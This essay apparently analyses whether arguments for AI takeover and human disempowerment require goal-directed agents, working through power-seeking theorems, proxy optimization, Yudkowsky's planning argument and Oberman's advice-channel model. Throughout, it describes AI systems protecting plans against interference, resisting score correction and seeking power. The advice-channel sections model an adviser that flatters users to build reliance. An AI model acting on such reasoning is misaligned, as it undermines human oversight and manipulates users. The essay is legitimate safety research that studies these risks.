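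The model describes the state of the world by several attributes, and people are better off with more of any of them. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, more of one attribute means less of another. An AI receives a score that counts only some of the attributes. It changes the world step by step, within the limit on resources, until the score is as high as it can go. People can change the world only through the AI.

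If the process settles, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the AI could raise the score by trading a little of it for a little more of a counted one, so the process would not have settled.

This needn't be a disaster, since people may not lose much when one attribute falls to its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition. For any level of well-being, the possible states at least that good must form a *compact* set, which here means roughly that people can't stay that well off while some attribute grows or shrinks without limit. If this condition holds and a missing attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete score will eventually push people below any given level of well-being. If the condition fails, an AI could maximize some incomplete score while people kept returning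 to a tolerable level.

### Dividing ten units

Suppose a society divides 10 units of resources between manufactured goods, *a*, and clean water, *b*. The value of a division is ln *a* + ln *b*, but the score counts only *a*. Doubling either amount always adds the same value, so no realistic quantity of goods makes up for running out of water.

| Division (*a*, *b*) | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|
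| (5, 5) | 5 | 3.22 |
| (9, 1) | 9 | 2.20 |
| (9.9, 0.1) | 9.9 | −0.01 |
| (9.99, 0.01) | 9.99 | −2.30 |

Most of the loss in value comes from the last step in the table, which lowers the value by 2.29 and raises the score by less than 1%, whereas the step from (5, 5) to (9, 1) lowers it by only 1.02 and raises the score by 80%. If the same process had started at (1, 9), it would have raised the value from 2.20 to 3.22 before lowering it again.

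Both of the theorem's conditions matter. If the value were *a* + *b*, every division would have a value of 10, so ignoring water would not lower it. If a law guaranteed everyone's water by keeping *b* at 1 or more, the process would stop at (9, 1), with a value of 2.20.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a milder example. A site's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The site's value is the sum of these four amounts, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The best division is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the score counts only revenue and engagement, and the other two can't fall below zero, the total is at most about 14.1. Losing 30% of the value is bad for the site but not catastrophic. Whether the loss would be larger in other cases depends on how low the neglected attributes can fall and how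 badly people need them.

The process needs no plan. A rule that moves 1% of the remaining water budget into goods at each step, without representing anything, would take the society from (5, 5) to (9.9, 0.1) in 390 steps. The proxy argument therefore does not depend on goals in the strong sense.

The argument still depends on power. The rule causes a disaster only because it can move the entire budget. If it controlled just one of the ten units, it would stop at (6, 4), which is worth 3.18, almost as much as an equal division. The model gives the AI all the power from the start, because people can act only through the AI and its only constraint is the limit on resources.

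The proxy argument also depends on the score staying the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can benefit if they change the score at regular intervals. In the example, people could start counting water whenever *b* fell below 4. A proponent of the proxy argument must therefore explain why people who are running out of water don't correct the score. In the standard argument, the reason is that the AI would resist. The proponent could say instead that nobody notices in time, or that too many people profit from the score, but these are claims about people and institutions that the theorem doesn't support.

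### Danger in the plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended a version of the plan argument in conversations with Ngo in September 2021. He described solving a hard problem as searching through possible actions for ones whose results score highly. He thought the danger comes from the strength of the search, whatever mechanism carries it out. As an illustration, he suggested replacing the imagined AI that maximizes paperclips with a malfunctioning time machine that has no mind and emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and any sufficiently strong search for paperclips may find it.

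The argument has roughly four steps.

1. People will want results so difficult that they can't find a plan for them by themselves.
2. They will use AI to search a huge number of plans and keep those that score best.
3. Plans that score well on a very difficult task will usually include gaining resources and avoiding interference.
4. So if somebody or something carries out such a plan, people will probably lose control of resources they need.

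A small calculation shows why difficulty matters. Suppose a search ranks plans by their chance of success. Each year, there is a 5% chance that other people will interrupt an unprotected plan. Protecting the plan, say by acquiring so many resources that nobody can stop it, removes this risk but has a 2% chance of ruining the project. If the project takes a month, the unprotected plan is better, with a 99.6% chance of success against 98%. If it takes thirty years, the unprotected plan has only a 21% chance. Protection is worthwhile for any project longer than about five months, regardless of who is searching or why.

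But this depends on how the search scores plans. If the people who set it up accept only plans they can stop at any time, the search will discard the protected ones, and the thirty-year project will probably fail. The plan argument therefore partly depends on the proxy argument, since it holds only if the score leaves out people's ability to intervene, or if people would rather give up that ability than the project.

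Ngo raised the related possibility that developers could train a planner to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system capable of designing microscopic machines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. He also doubted that training would separate the desirable and undesirable parts of a plan, because to the system both are steps that lead to the result.

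The third step is also vague, because there is no neutral way to count plans. A plan to cure a disease by seizing a hospital has many variants, one for each hospital, but so does a plan to cure it by asking a hospital to take part. The danger depends on which plans a real search would reach and rank highly. Yudkowsky claimed that avoiding dangerous plans would take hard work that nobody yet knew how to do, not that such plans are inevitable.

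### Who carries the plan out

A written plan has no effect unless someone or something acts on it. Ngo distinguished an AI that works out the best plan for a hypothetical situation from one that chooses its words to reach a goal of its own. Yudkowsky agreed that the planner might be somewhat safer, but said people overestimate the difference, because someone could give it the actual situation as its hypothetical one and connect its output to something that acts. He also didn't think it would help much to put a person between the AI and the world. If an AI designs a strand of DNA, it makes no obvious difference whether the AI sends the design to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email.

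That is persuasive as long as the person doesn't understand what the DNA will do. But most people would refuse to follow a plan if they understood that it included disabling everybody's off switches. So if people carry out the plan, the argument also depends on the plan's harmful parts being too complicated for them to recognize, or on some of them wanting the harm.

The plan must also work even when people object to it and respond. If it has twenty steps and people could respond to each in three ways, a document that covered every sequence of responses would need 3^20 branches, or about 3.5 billion. Yudkowsky similarly observed that a bureaucratic rulebook that worked as well as an intelligent planner would need an unmanageable number of rules for what to do in each situation.

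In practice, then, a plan that adapts to resistance needs a planner who revises it along the way. Together, the planner, the plan and the machines that carry it out form an agent for at least as long as the project lasts. If people do the revising, the agent is the organization they form with the AI.

An engineered virus that spread before anyone noticed would avoid this, because it would meet no resistance and nobody would have to revise the plan. Such a plan could be lethal without an agent to pursue it. The search that found it would still have to represent outcomes and use them to choose among plans, which is much of what the strong sense requires, but it wouldn't need goals that lasted beyond the question. The harm would depend on a person asking for a very difficult result and then releasing something they didn't understand. That is a serious risk, but it is closer to an accident with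 a dangerous technology than to a takeover.

### A thin sense of "wanting"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make their fullest case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Learning to Want*, an online supplement to its third chapter, they say that building AI systems that can do impressive enough things will tend to make them want things. By "want" they mean only that the systems will behave as though they wanted something, reliably steering the world toward certain kinds of outcomes, anticipating obstacles, adapting to changing circumstances and staying focused. The systems may or may not have anything like human feelings.

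*Computers Don't Want* (Computational Complexity, 2025), a critical review, grants that a crafty sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed, but questions the earlier step of reasoning about AI as though it had agency and preferences. The book's definition is compatible with the claim in the review's title, since the book doesn't say that computers have desires in the human sense. The review's question is still a good one, because by Dennett's criterion describing AI this way is justified only where it predicts behaviour reliably.

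The definition is thin only because it leaves out feelings. An AI that anticipated obstacles and stayed focused on an outcome as circumstances changed would come close to being goal-directed in the strong sense. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid a dispute about consciousness, which Carlsmith's argument didn't need to settle either, but their argument still depends on goals.

*The Road to Wanting*, another supplement, illustrates the behaviour with an experiment by the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre. The wasp he studied leaves a captured cricket at the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes back for the cricket. Fabre moved the cricket a short distance each time she was inside. One wasp repeated the whole routine about forty times. In another colony, a wasp seemed to learn after two or three repetitions and dragged the cricket straight in. The second wasp looks as though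 she has an aim because she changes her method when it fails.

Even so, this is a very local kind of wanting, and the same is true of chess programs. An earlier essay, *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, argues that an AI's failure at long tasks and its apparent lack of desires are more or less the same fact. In its discussion of chess, a program that wins however its opponent plays behaves as though it had a goal of checkmate, so it already shows some wanting of this type. One commenter objected that the program would do nothing if somebody turned the board over or refused to move its pieces. The essay and the commenter are both right, because the program has goals only on the board.

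Another reply to the same essay suggests a way to tell whether a system has a lasting aim or merely answers questions about aims. The test is to ask the system which action would produce the most of one thing, and then which would produce the most of another. For example, a user might ask a planner for a factory schedule that maximizes output, and then for one that minimizes energy use. If the second schedule keeps output high by wasting energy, the planner seems to have an aim of its own. If both schedules do what the user asked, the aims came from the user. A planner that gives the second result could solve long and difficult problems without having an aim of its own, which counts against the essay's thesis.

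Yudkowsky and Soares also expect lasting aims because of how AI is trained. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* explains that training left Sable, an imaginary AI in their book, with tendencies to pursue knowledge and skill, to probe the limits of every problem and never to waste a scarce resource. Sable then applies these tendencies outside the tasks in which it learned them. If training does instil drives like these, the plan argument no longer needs a person to request and carry out a harmful plan. But the AI's drives then explain the danger, and the critics of the standard argument doubt that AI would have such drives.

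### A ball in a valley

A definition of optimization that doesn't mention minds would help a goal-free version of the argument. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) calls something an *optimizing system* if it tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a much larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even if disturbed along the way. The definition applies to a whole system and doesn't require separating the thing that optimizes from the thing it acts on.

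He begins with a program that calculates the square root of two by starting from a guess and repeatedly correcting it. If someone overwrites the current guess while the program is running, the program corrects the new value and arrives at the same answer, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong result. A group of builders with materials and a blueprint is also an optimizing system, since they will rebuild a wall that someone knocks down. A satellite isn't, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a small push.

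A ball in a valley is a hard case because it fits the definition: it ends up at the bottom wherever someone puts it and however they nudge it while it rolls. Flint accepts this and treats the difference between a ball and a mind as a matter of degree. If a robot's task is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can cope with many more disturbances, including a barrier across the slope. He measures *robustness* by how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. He also considers *retargetability*, or whether a tiny change could give the system a different target. Changing a few numbers in the robot's memory would send the ball elsewhere, but no tiny change to a plain valley would do this.

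Flint's definition closely matches the weak sense of goal-directedness, so an argument that uses it avoids agents. For the same reason, optimization by itself can't explain why AI would be dangerous. A ball always reaches its target, yet it is harmless and easy to stop. The danger must come from robustness to people's attempts to intervene. Gravity can correct for a nudge to the ball, but not for any other intervention. A robot that could overcome nearly all interventions would have to recognize new obstacles and find ways around them, which would make it an agent.

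One critic argued that the definition leaves out learning. The critic said that an agent can steer events toward an outcome in many possible worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. If we ignore that, "optimization risks" would also include pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for quite different remedies. Flint had placed optimizing systems between agents and AI services in general, but his example of an optimizing system that isn't an agent was a tree, and the critic wanted an example that was an AI. The square root program is one possible example, but it does nothing outside its own memory.

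Even the lower boundary of what counts as an optimizing system is unclear. Flint cites a billiard table as a system without targets, because a small change to one ball leads to a very different final arrangement. A reader replied that on a frictionless table all the balls would eventually fall into the pockets, so the system does have a target. Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, says in *Defining optimization* that no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system exists, although people tend to think they know one when they see it. Dovetail reserves "agent" for a special type of optimization process that is "trying" to bring about the changes, unlike a ball rolling into a valley. The group considers agents especially dangerous, so its account of the danger doesn't rely on optimization alone.

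### Optimization as a set of services

K. Eric Drexler thinks people can have very strong optimization without a general agent. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes AI as a growing collection of *services*, each of which performs a type of task. One of the tasks is to develop new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could do. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and progress wouldn't depend on them. Language translation is his example of a service that might become superhuman and still be safe.

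In response to the proxy argument, Drexler holds that strong optimization is also a strong constraint. Suppose engineers have a program search for the lightest bridge that can carry a given load, using a fixed amount of computing time. The harder they optimize the program, the less computing time it can spend on anything that doesn't make the bridge lighter, and time spent modelling the engineers would worsen its score. The score may still leave something out, such as how the bridge behaves in a high wind, so the bridge may be bad. But the program controls only the steel in one design, which is a small part of the ten units in the earlier example.

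In reply to the plan argument, Drexler says that designing something difficult consists of distinct subtasks, such as proposing designs, testing them and predicting what people would object to, and that separate systems can perform these. He adds that a group of rational agents needn't behave like one rational agent, as the board of Alice, Bob and Carol showed. He also uses the standard argument's premise that any level of intelligence can serve any goal. If so, it can serve limited goals, such as translating a page by noon, and many of these give a system little reason to gather resources. Drexler does expect some drift toward gathering them, which he calls a *tropism*, after the biological term for responses like a plant's growth toward light. But he denies that a system with tropisms is equivalent to an agent with a will.

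Yudkowsky replied to proposals of this type that it is hard to build one ability without also building related ones. A system built to drive red cars very well will almost be able to drive blue ones, although it has never needed to. Likewise, he expected an AI that could design revolutionary machines to be close to one that could outwit people. He made exceptions for narrower work, such as proving theorems that a computer can check, but doubted that such work could achieve what he thought necessary, a *pivotal act* that would prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

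So the disagreement is partly about which tasks people need AI for. Ngo offered some evidence that limited systems are possible, observing in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that several "grand challenges" in AI, including chess, had been met by systems much less general than people had expected. Yudkowsky granted that he couldn't have predicted in 2008 that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would succeed by 2021 without human-level general intelligence. But he thought designing complex machines from proteins was a different sort of problem, partly because the designer would have to form hypotheses about the real world and think up experiments.

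Drexler's picture is a good reply to the claim that strong optimization must produce an agent, but it doesn't guarantee safety. He says that AI services could empower malicious people, produce addictive applications and make dangerous agents easier to build, and that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need more study. For example, a scheduling service could keep calling on design, purchasing and security services until a factory reaches its target, treating every human objection as a delay to work around. The collection would behave like an agent even if none of the services was one. Customers who pay for finished results would have a reason to connect services like this, so the limits on the services would last only as long as people deliberately maintained them.

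### Two meanings of one word

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon claimed in 2021 that the standard argument depends on two senses of "intelligence". According to Häggström (2021), *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, they reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think the first concerns *general* intelligence, meaning all human cognitive abilities, at a human level or above, while the second concerns *instrumental* intelligence, meaning skill at achieving whatever goals one has. In their view, an AI with superhuman general intelligence would also be superhuman at ethics, so it would reflect on its goals and wouldn't turn everyone into paperclips.

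Häggström replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. An AI that wants paperclips can consider whether to preserve ecosystems instead, but it would judge both goals by how well they serve paperclip production, so it will usually keep its own. It might switch if, for example, a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the first AI adopted the more powerful AI's goal, but it would still be switching for the sake of paperclips. If such an AI changed its mind for ethical reasons, Häggström says, this would show that its goal had never been simply to maximize paperclips. He leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that might move it.

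His reply shows that the standard argument can be consistent, but not that training is likely to produce AI systems with a final goal by which they judge everything else. His last point also makes the goal permanent by definition.

"Optimization" has a similar double meaning. It can mean pushing up a score, as in training a neural network, ranking videos or finding the square root of two. It can also mean a flexible search for ways to reach an outcome in the open world, including ways round the people who object. AI companies are applying more and more optimization in the first sense, and people would struggle to stop a very strong optimizer in the second sense. Anyone who combines these claims without noticing the change in meaning will conclude too easily that AI is becoming impossible to stop. A program that finds square roots by improving a guess, for example, recovers very well if someone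 overwrites the guess, but it cannot stop anyone from unplugging the computer.

Neither argument has to make this mistake. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use "optimization" to mean increasing a score, and they stipulate that nobody else can change the world. Yudkowsky uses it to mean a flexible search, and he gave a reason why increasing scores might produce one. Hard tasks contain many subproblems, and training may find a general method that solves them all before it finds a separate trick for each. Evidence can support or undermine this claim about training.

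Häggström's solution of keeping to one sense works here too, but each sense of "optimization" limits the argument. If the word means flexible search, the argument is consistent and explains why people might fail to intervene, but it depends on systems that plan, and a lasting takeover would also require them to keep their goals. If it means pushing up a score, no AI needs a goal, but catastrophe follows only where a badly scored process controls most of what people need and people can't or won't change the score.

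## Whether power can be defined without anyone who seeks it

The proxy argument and the arguments from selection both end with people losing control of things they depend on, so stating them without goals still requires some notion of power, even if no AI wants power. In everyday speech, people who lose power usually lose it to somebody. If every workable definition of power required someone to gain what others lose, an argument with no agent in its premises would still have one in its conclusion.

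### Three ways to lose power

"Power" can mean *power to*, the ability to bring about outcomes, or *power over*, the ability to determine what others do or get. Bales uses this distinction in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* to separate three possible meanings of human disempowerment.

- *Domination*: somebody has illegitimate power over people.
- *Incapacitation*: people lose the power to build flourishing lives, for example by getting food and shelter or forming friendships.
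- *Disenfranchisement*: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Domination, by definition, requires an agent who dominates. Power over somebody is, roughly, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and it isn't always bad. A good basketball coach has it, and the players consent because the training improves them. Bales suggests that whether such power is illegitimate depends partly on whether its holder could use it against people's interests, or without regard for them. A flood can also get people to leave their homes, but it makes no sense to ask whether a flood has regard for their interests. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, someone can dominate others without using their power over them, so a person with a kind master is still dominated because they remain at the master's mercy.

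Incapacitation doesn't require an agent that seeks power, since a drought can incapacitate a farming village. It is less clear whether disenfranchisement does. Bales describes it as AI systems, rather than humans, playing the key role in how society develops, which sounds like a transfer of power. But he measures it by how little influence humans have, and he adds that extinction would probably cause it too. An asteroid that caused extinction could therefore disenfranchise humanity without gaining any influence. Humanity could also be largely disenfranchised but not incapacitated if people lived well on Earth while AI systems decided what happened in the rest of the galaxy.

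A goal-free argument could therefore end in either of the last two kinds, but neither follows automatically from AI becoming powerful. Bales points out that arguing people will lose power if AI gains it, because one party's gain is always another's loss, mixes two senses of the word. Domination is always gained at someone else's expense, but "power to" need not be. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more, and the patients can do more too. The instrumental convergence thesis is about "power to", so the standard argument needs a further reason why AI systems' gains would be people's losses.

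Bales considers several reasons AI systems might incapacitate or disenfranchise people. They might take scarce resources, or control people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. Control would make sense only if the systems were strong enough to impose it but not so strong that people had nothing to offer or threaten them with, a range he calls the *Goldilocks zone*. Even then, trade might take fewer resources than force. In his view, severe incapacitation and disenfranchisement become plausible mainly if some systems have *broadly scoped* goals, which extend over long periods and large scales. A stock-trading system whose goal is always to make more money has such a goal, whereas one that has to advise on a single trade within a minute doesn't.

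A more relevant possibility appears only in Bales's notes. Many systems with narrow goals might each take a little and together deprive people of what they need, much as locusts strip a field that no single locust could seriously damage. Bales sets this aside because modelling it would take a separate paper. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops a related possibility, in which AI weakens human influence step by step without any sudden takeover.

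### What a position makes possible

To claim that people have lost power to, one needs some way of telling how much they had. The best-known mathematical measure comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, whose authors include Rohin Shah. It describes a world with a limited number of states. In each round, the system moves from one state to another and gets a reward *R* that depends on the state it is in. Later rewards count for less, by a *discount factor* g between 0 and 1. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out the measure as follows:

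POWER(s) = ((1 − g) / g) × the average, over randomly drawn reward functions R, of [V∗(s) − R(s)]

Here V∗(s) is the highest total reward anyone could collect from state s onwards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, since power concerns what one can still do. The factor in front keeps the result finite as g approaches 1 and makes it something like an average reward per round.

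POWER is a property of a position, so it can be defined without anyone who seeks it. V∗ refers to the best possible use of the position, which requires only that an agent could be there. An empty cockpit, for example, gives a lot of power in this sense.

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off permanently or enter a workshop with three benches, where it can stay at one bench or move between them. Being off and being at each bench have independent random rewards, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The POWER of being off is 0.5, the average of a single draw, while the POWER of being in the workshop is 0.75, the average of the best of three draws. A robot that gives little weight to any single round will go wherever the reward is highest. Each of the four places is equally likely to have the highest reward, so entering the workshop is the best choice with probability 3/4.

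Now suppose the developers have trained the robot so that being off after it finishes its work has the highest reward of the four. Its best policy is then never to enter the workshop. The workshop's POWER is still 0.75, because the formula averages over rewards that this robot doesn't have.

Turner and colleagues' result holds even when rewards aren't spread evenly. There are 24 ways to assign any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, to the four places, and the largest ends up in the workshop in 18 of them. Their theorems generalise this. If one position offers a relabelled copy of everything that another offers, then the first is the more powerful one in at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the second is. Under some further conditions, moving to the first is also the best choice in at least as many arrangements as moving to the second. Since being off usually offers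 only one thing, most arrangements favour staying on. Going beyond their theorems, they also conjecture that very patient optimal systems would tend to gather resources to the detriment of other agents.

### From optimal systems to retargetable ones

Real AI systems rarely make the best possible choice, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimal choice with a much weaker condition, retargetability. A system is *retargetable*, in roughly Flint's sense, if changing some parameter, such as the reward, redirects its choices. Many of the decision-making methods they consider, which range from optimal to random and include learning from experience, meet this condition. They find that retargetability is enough to produce a tendency to seek power.

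A clumsier version of the robot shows why. Suppose it goes to the best place 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four places at random. If the best place is a bench, it enters the workshop 90% of the time (60% from choosing the best place, plus 30% from random picks). If the best place is the off state, it enters only 30% of the time. It therefore enters the workshop more often than not in 18 of the 24 arrangements, the same 18 as the perfect robot.

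This removes much of what critics disputed, because the robot needn't maximize anything, have consistent preferences or look far ahead. But it changes what "seeking power" means. A robot that always chose where to go by drawing lots would enter the workshop three times out of four, because the workshop contains three of the four places. If someone carried that robot to the off switch, it wouldn't resist. The theorems concern how often systems end up where there are more options, and a system can have that tendency without working around people who try to stop it.

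The result also still depends on counting, because it holds for most parameter settings and developers don't choose settings at random. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, overlook this when they reply to the objection that future AI may be a bundle of competing heuristics rather than a consistent maximizer. They argue that training selects heuristics for their usefulness, so these may well include dangerous ways of gaining power, particularly since seeking power is optimal for most reward functions. The point about usefulness is reasonable. The point about most reward functions adds little, because training uses a few rewards that people chose, and a theorem about most rewards doesn't show whether power is useful for those few. Their main reply is that highly capable AI will be able to plan, and so will recognise the value of power. That may be right, but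 it relies again on the strong sense of goal-directedness.

### Where the random goals come from

Thorstad presses this point with an example about himself. Faced with an old lady who wants to cross the street, he values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Shuffling these values among the four actions makes a crime the best option three times in four, the same proportion as for the robot. It would be absurd to conclude that he nearly became a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the proportion without making him any more dangerous. The shuffle leaves out how he came to have his values, which is what matters.

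Thorstad had made a similar complaint in his earlier working paper, where he calls the theorems *designer-neutral* because they assume almost nothing about the people who build the system. At most, he says, they show that designers should use some judgment. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that with so few assumptions only a handful of aims are widely useful: keeping one's options open, keeping one's present goals, and leaving less to chance. Power over humanity isn't obviously among them. Disempowering people might even close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

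Thorstad also objects to the way options are counted. Developers could replace the single off state with *Dreamland*, a large set of connected states that the system can never leave, in which it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If the robot could choose between the three benches and nine such states, random rewards would send it to Dreamland nine times in twelve. So either most AI systems would choose Dreamland, which would make the danger easy to fix, or a sensible system would value the nine states alike because they are much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, but it means that the number of states alone doesn't show what a system will do, so we can't infer much from there being only one off state.

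Thorstad is right that the counting proves very little, but his own confidence also needs other support. He thinks a highly intelligent system would, even with imperfect training, reliably conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. Part of his evidence is that GPT-4o, when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, refused for the correct moral reasons. This shows moral understanding, as he intended, but it is only weak evidence of what a system would do. In tests by Mazeika and colleagues, even the largest models often failed to act on the preferences they had stated. Carlsmith's third premise raises the question of whether training instils good enough values, and shuffling rewards can't answer it for either side.

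In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to save the sound part of the thesis. He explicitly treats the random draw as representing our ignorance of an agent's goals. The draw must not favour any outcome in advance or rule out any set of goals, and it must give complete indifference zero probability. He also defines power more generally, as the range of *lotteries* an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. This lets him drop the earlier theorems' assumption that agents maximize a discounted sum of rewards. He still assumes that they maximize expected utility, though he doubts the coherence arguments for that assumption.

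An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers all the same lotteries plus others. If the position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, even if getting there carries a small risk. Survival is usually such a position, because a surviving agent could get roughly the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

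Such clear cases are rare, since most real choices open up some possibilities and close others. To compare positions more widely, Tarsney tries counting one range as larger if it contains a relabelled copy of the other. But on this measure, having more power no longer makes a position a more likely choice. Two vending machines illustrate his counterexample. The first gives coffee with probability 1/2, tea with probability 1/3 and nothing with probability 1/6. The second has two buttons. One gives tea with probability 1/2 and coffee with probability 1/3, the other gives tea with probability 2/3 and coffee with probability 1/6, and both give nothing with probability 1/6. The second machine counts as having more power, since its first button is the first machine with coffee and tea swapped, and it has another button too. But anyone who prefers coffee will choose the first machine, and anyone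 who prefers tea will choose the second. If we know nothing about a customer's tastes, the extra button doesn't help us guess which machine they will choose.

Tarsney concludes that the claim has some truth to it but may not help much with prediction unless we know something about the agent's goals. He thinks it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the case that matters most for a takeover. However, such a chance would matter mainly to a very capable system with broadly scoped goals.

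### Power to help

Thorstad adds that power in Turner's sense is compatible with benevolence. Having it means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which might be to benefit humanity or save the whales. A charity with more money has more power of this kind, and the people it helps may too. High POWER for an AI system therefore doesn't imply low POWER for anyone else. To conclude that people lose out, one needs a separate premise, either that the system's goals conflict with theirs or that it uses up something they need.

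A goal-free argument could avoid this problem by measuring people's power directly. Suppose a town offers four kinds of work and automation leaves only one. With random rewards as before, the town's POWER falls from 0.80 to 0.50, even if nobody gained or sought power. But random rewards are a poor model of people, who have goals of their own. If the town lost the one kind of work that everybody wanted and gained five that nobody wanted, its POWER would rise from 0.80 to 0.89. Any useful measure of disempowerment has to account for what the people affected care about.

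### An adviser that can only talk

Adam Oberman, of McGill University, offers a measure of power that doesn't depend on anyone seeking it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) examines an old proposal in AI safety to build systems that only answer questions. Oberman argues that people may be able to ignore each piece of advice, which makes such a system seem safe, and still lose that ability over a long relationship. For example, a driver asks an assistant for directions, finds that they are usually right, and stops checking them. A year later the driver can't work out the route alone, even though the driver's goals never changed.

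In the model, ε is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. The next state of the world, x, depends on the present one and on the adviser's message m:

x(t+1) ~ (1 − ε(t)) × T₀(· | x(t)) + ε(t) × D(· | x(t), m(t))

In words, with probability 1 − ε the person does what they would have done anyway (T₀), and with probability ε they do what the message directs (D). Reliance itself then changes:

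ε(t+1) = (1 − δ) × ε(t) + η(m(t)) × (1 − ε(t))

Here η measures how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and reliance doesn't fade, a person who starts out ignoring the adviser follows it 10% of the time after one message, 19% after two, and eventually almost always. If δ is 0.05 instead, reliance settles at 0.1/0.15, or two thirds.

Oberman defines a person's power as the value they can guarantee whatever the adviser says. The person chooses a plan that doesn't depend on the adviser's messages, and the plan is then evaluated under the messages that are worst for them. This gives a guaranteed value for every possible set of preferences. Oberman assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone. Under that assumption, greater reliance never raises any of these values, so one can conclude that power falls or stays the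 same without averaging over random goals. He measures a particular person's loss by the preferences they had at the start.

In his smallest example, the person chooses each round between a hard task, worth 1 to them, and an easy task, worth 0. Alone, the person always does the hard task. The adviser's working messages all direct the person to the easy one, so the value the person can guarantee per round is 1 − ε, where ε is their reliance on the adviser. At a reliance of 19%, that value is 0.81.

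### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

In this example, the adviser's reward each round represents the user's approval. The most helpful answer gets the most immediate approval. A flattering message gets 0.1 less, but it raises the user's reliance on the adviser, ε, by 1% of its remaining distance from 1. Each unit of reliance then adds a unit of approval in every later round, because users who defer to the adviser question its answers less. The adviser discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.95 per round.

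If the adviser flatters in the first round, it gains 0.01 in each later round of the session, before discounting. A session of 15 rounds has 14 later rounds, so the discounted gain is 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴), or about 0.097. This is less than the 0.1 the adviser gives up by flattering. A sixteenth round brings the gain to about 0.102, so the best policy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16.

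The harm changes gradually even though the policy changes abruptly. In a session of 16 rounds, only the first flattering message is worth sending for the adviser, so reliance reaches 1% and the guaranteed value falls from 1 to 0.99. If the relationship never ends and reliance never fades, the same adviser flatters for 64 rounds and stops when the person follows it about 47% of the time. An adviser with a discount factor of 0.99 would stop only at about 90%, while one with a factor below about 0.91 would never begin. Oberman infers that the length of a relationship matters for safety as much as the adviser's disposition.

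A safety test at launch might confirm that the user ignores the adviser, and that no message can shift behaviour by more than the current level of reliance. The second limit rises with reliance, so every later message would pass that check while reliance kept growing. A fixed cap on reliance limits how much of the guarantee people can lose, but not the effects that build up over time. Suppose the cap allows a 5% chance that the person follows the advice in each round, and the adviser always urges an irreversible step, such as selling a family home. After 50 rounds, the chance that the person has taken it is about 92%. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance, but doesn't recover what people have already lost.

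### Whose will is it?

The influence equations do not require an agent. In the driving example, reliance grows because the directions are good, and a reliable printed map could have the same effect. In Oberman's numerical example, only flattery builds reliance, but the second equation would allow helpful answers to build it too. People could then lose the ability to manage alone even if nothing was trying to make them dependent.

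The result about flattery does need a goal, because the adviser gives up approval now to get more later. Oberman accepts this, writing that "anything optimized for approval has one". He considers it an advantage that his argument needs only this goal, while the earlier theorems needed a claim about most goals. Many companies train systems partly on users' approval, so the goal is much less speculative than a drive to control the universe.

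But an adviser could follow the best policy without being goal-directed in the strong sense. In an unending relationship, that policy is to flatter while reliance is below about 47% and otherwise just answer, a rule almost as simple as a thermostat's. Only the process that finds the rule has to account for long-term effects. That process could be a planner, or training that scores whole relationships instead of single answers. Training that scored each answer separately would not favour flattery that immediately lowers approval. The incentive therefore requires the adviser to be goal-directed only in the weak sense, provided that developers optimize for long-term approval.

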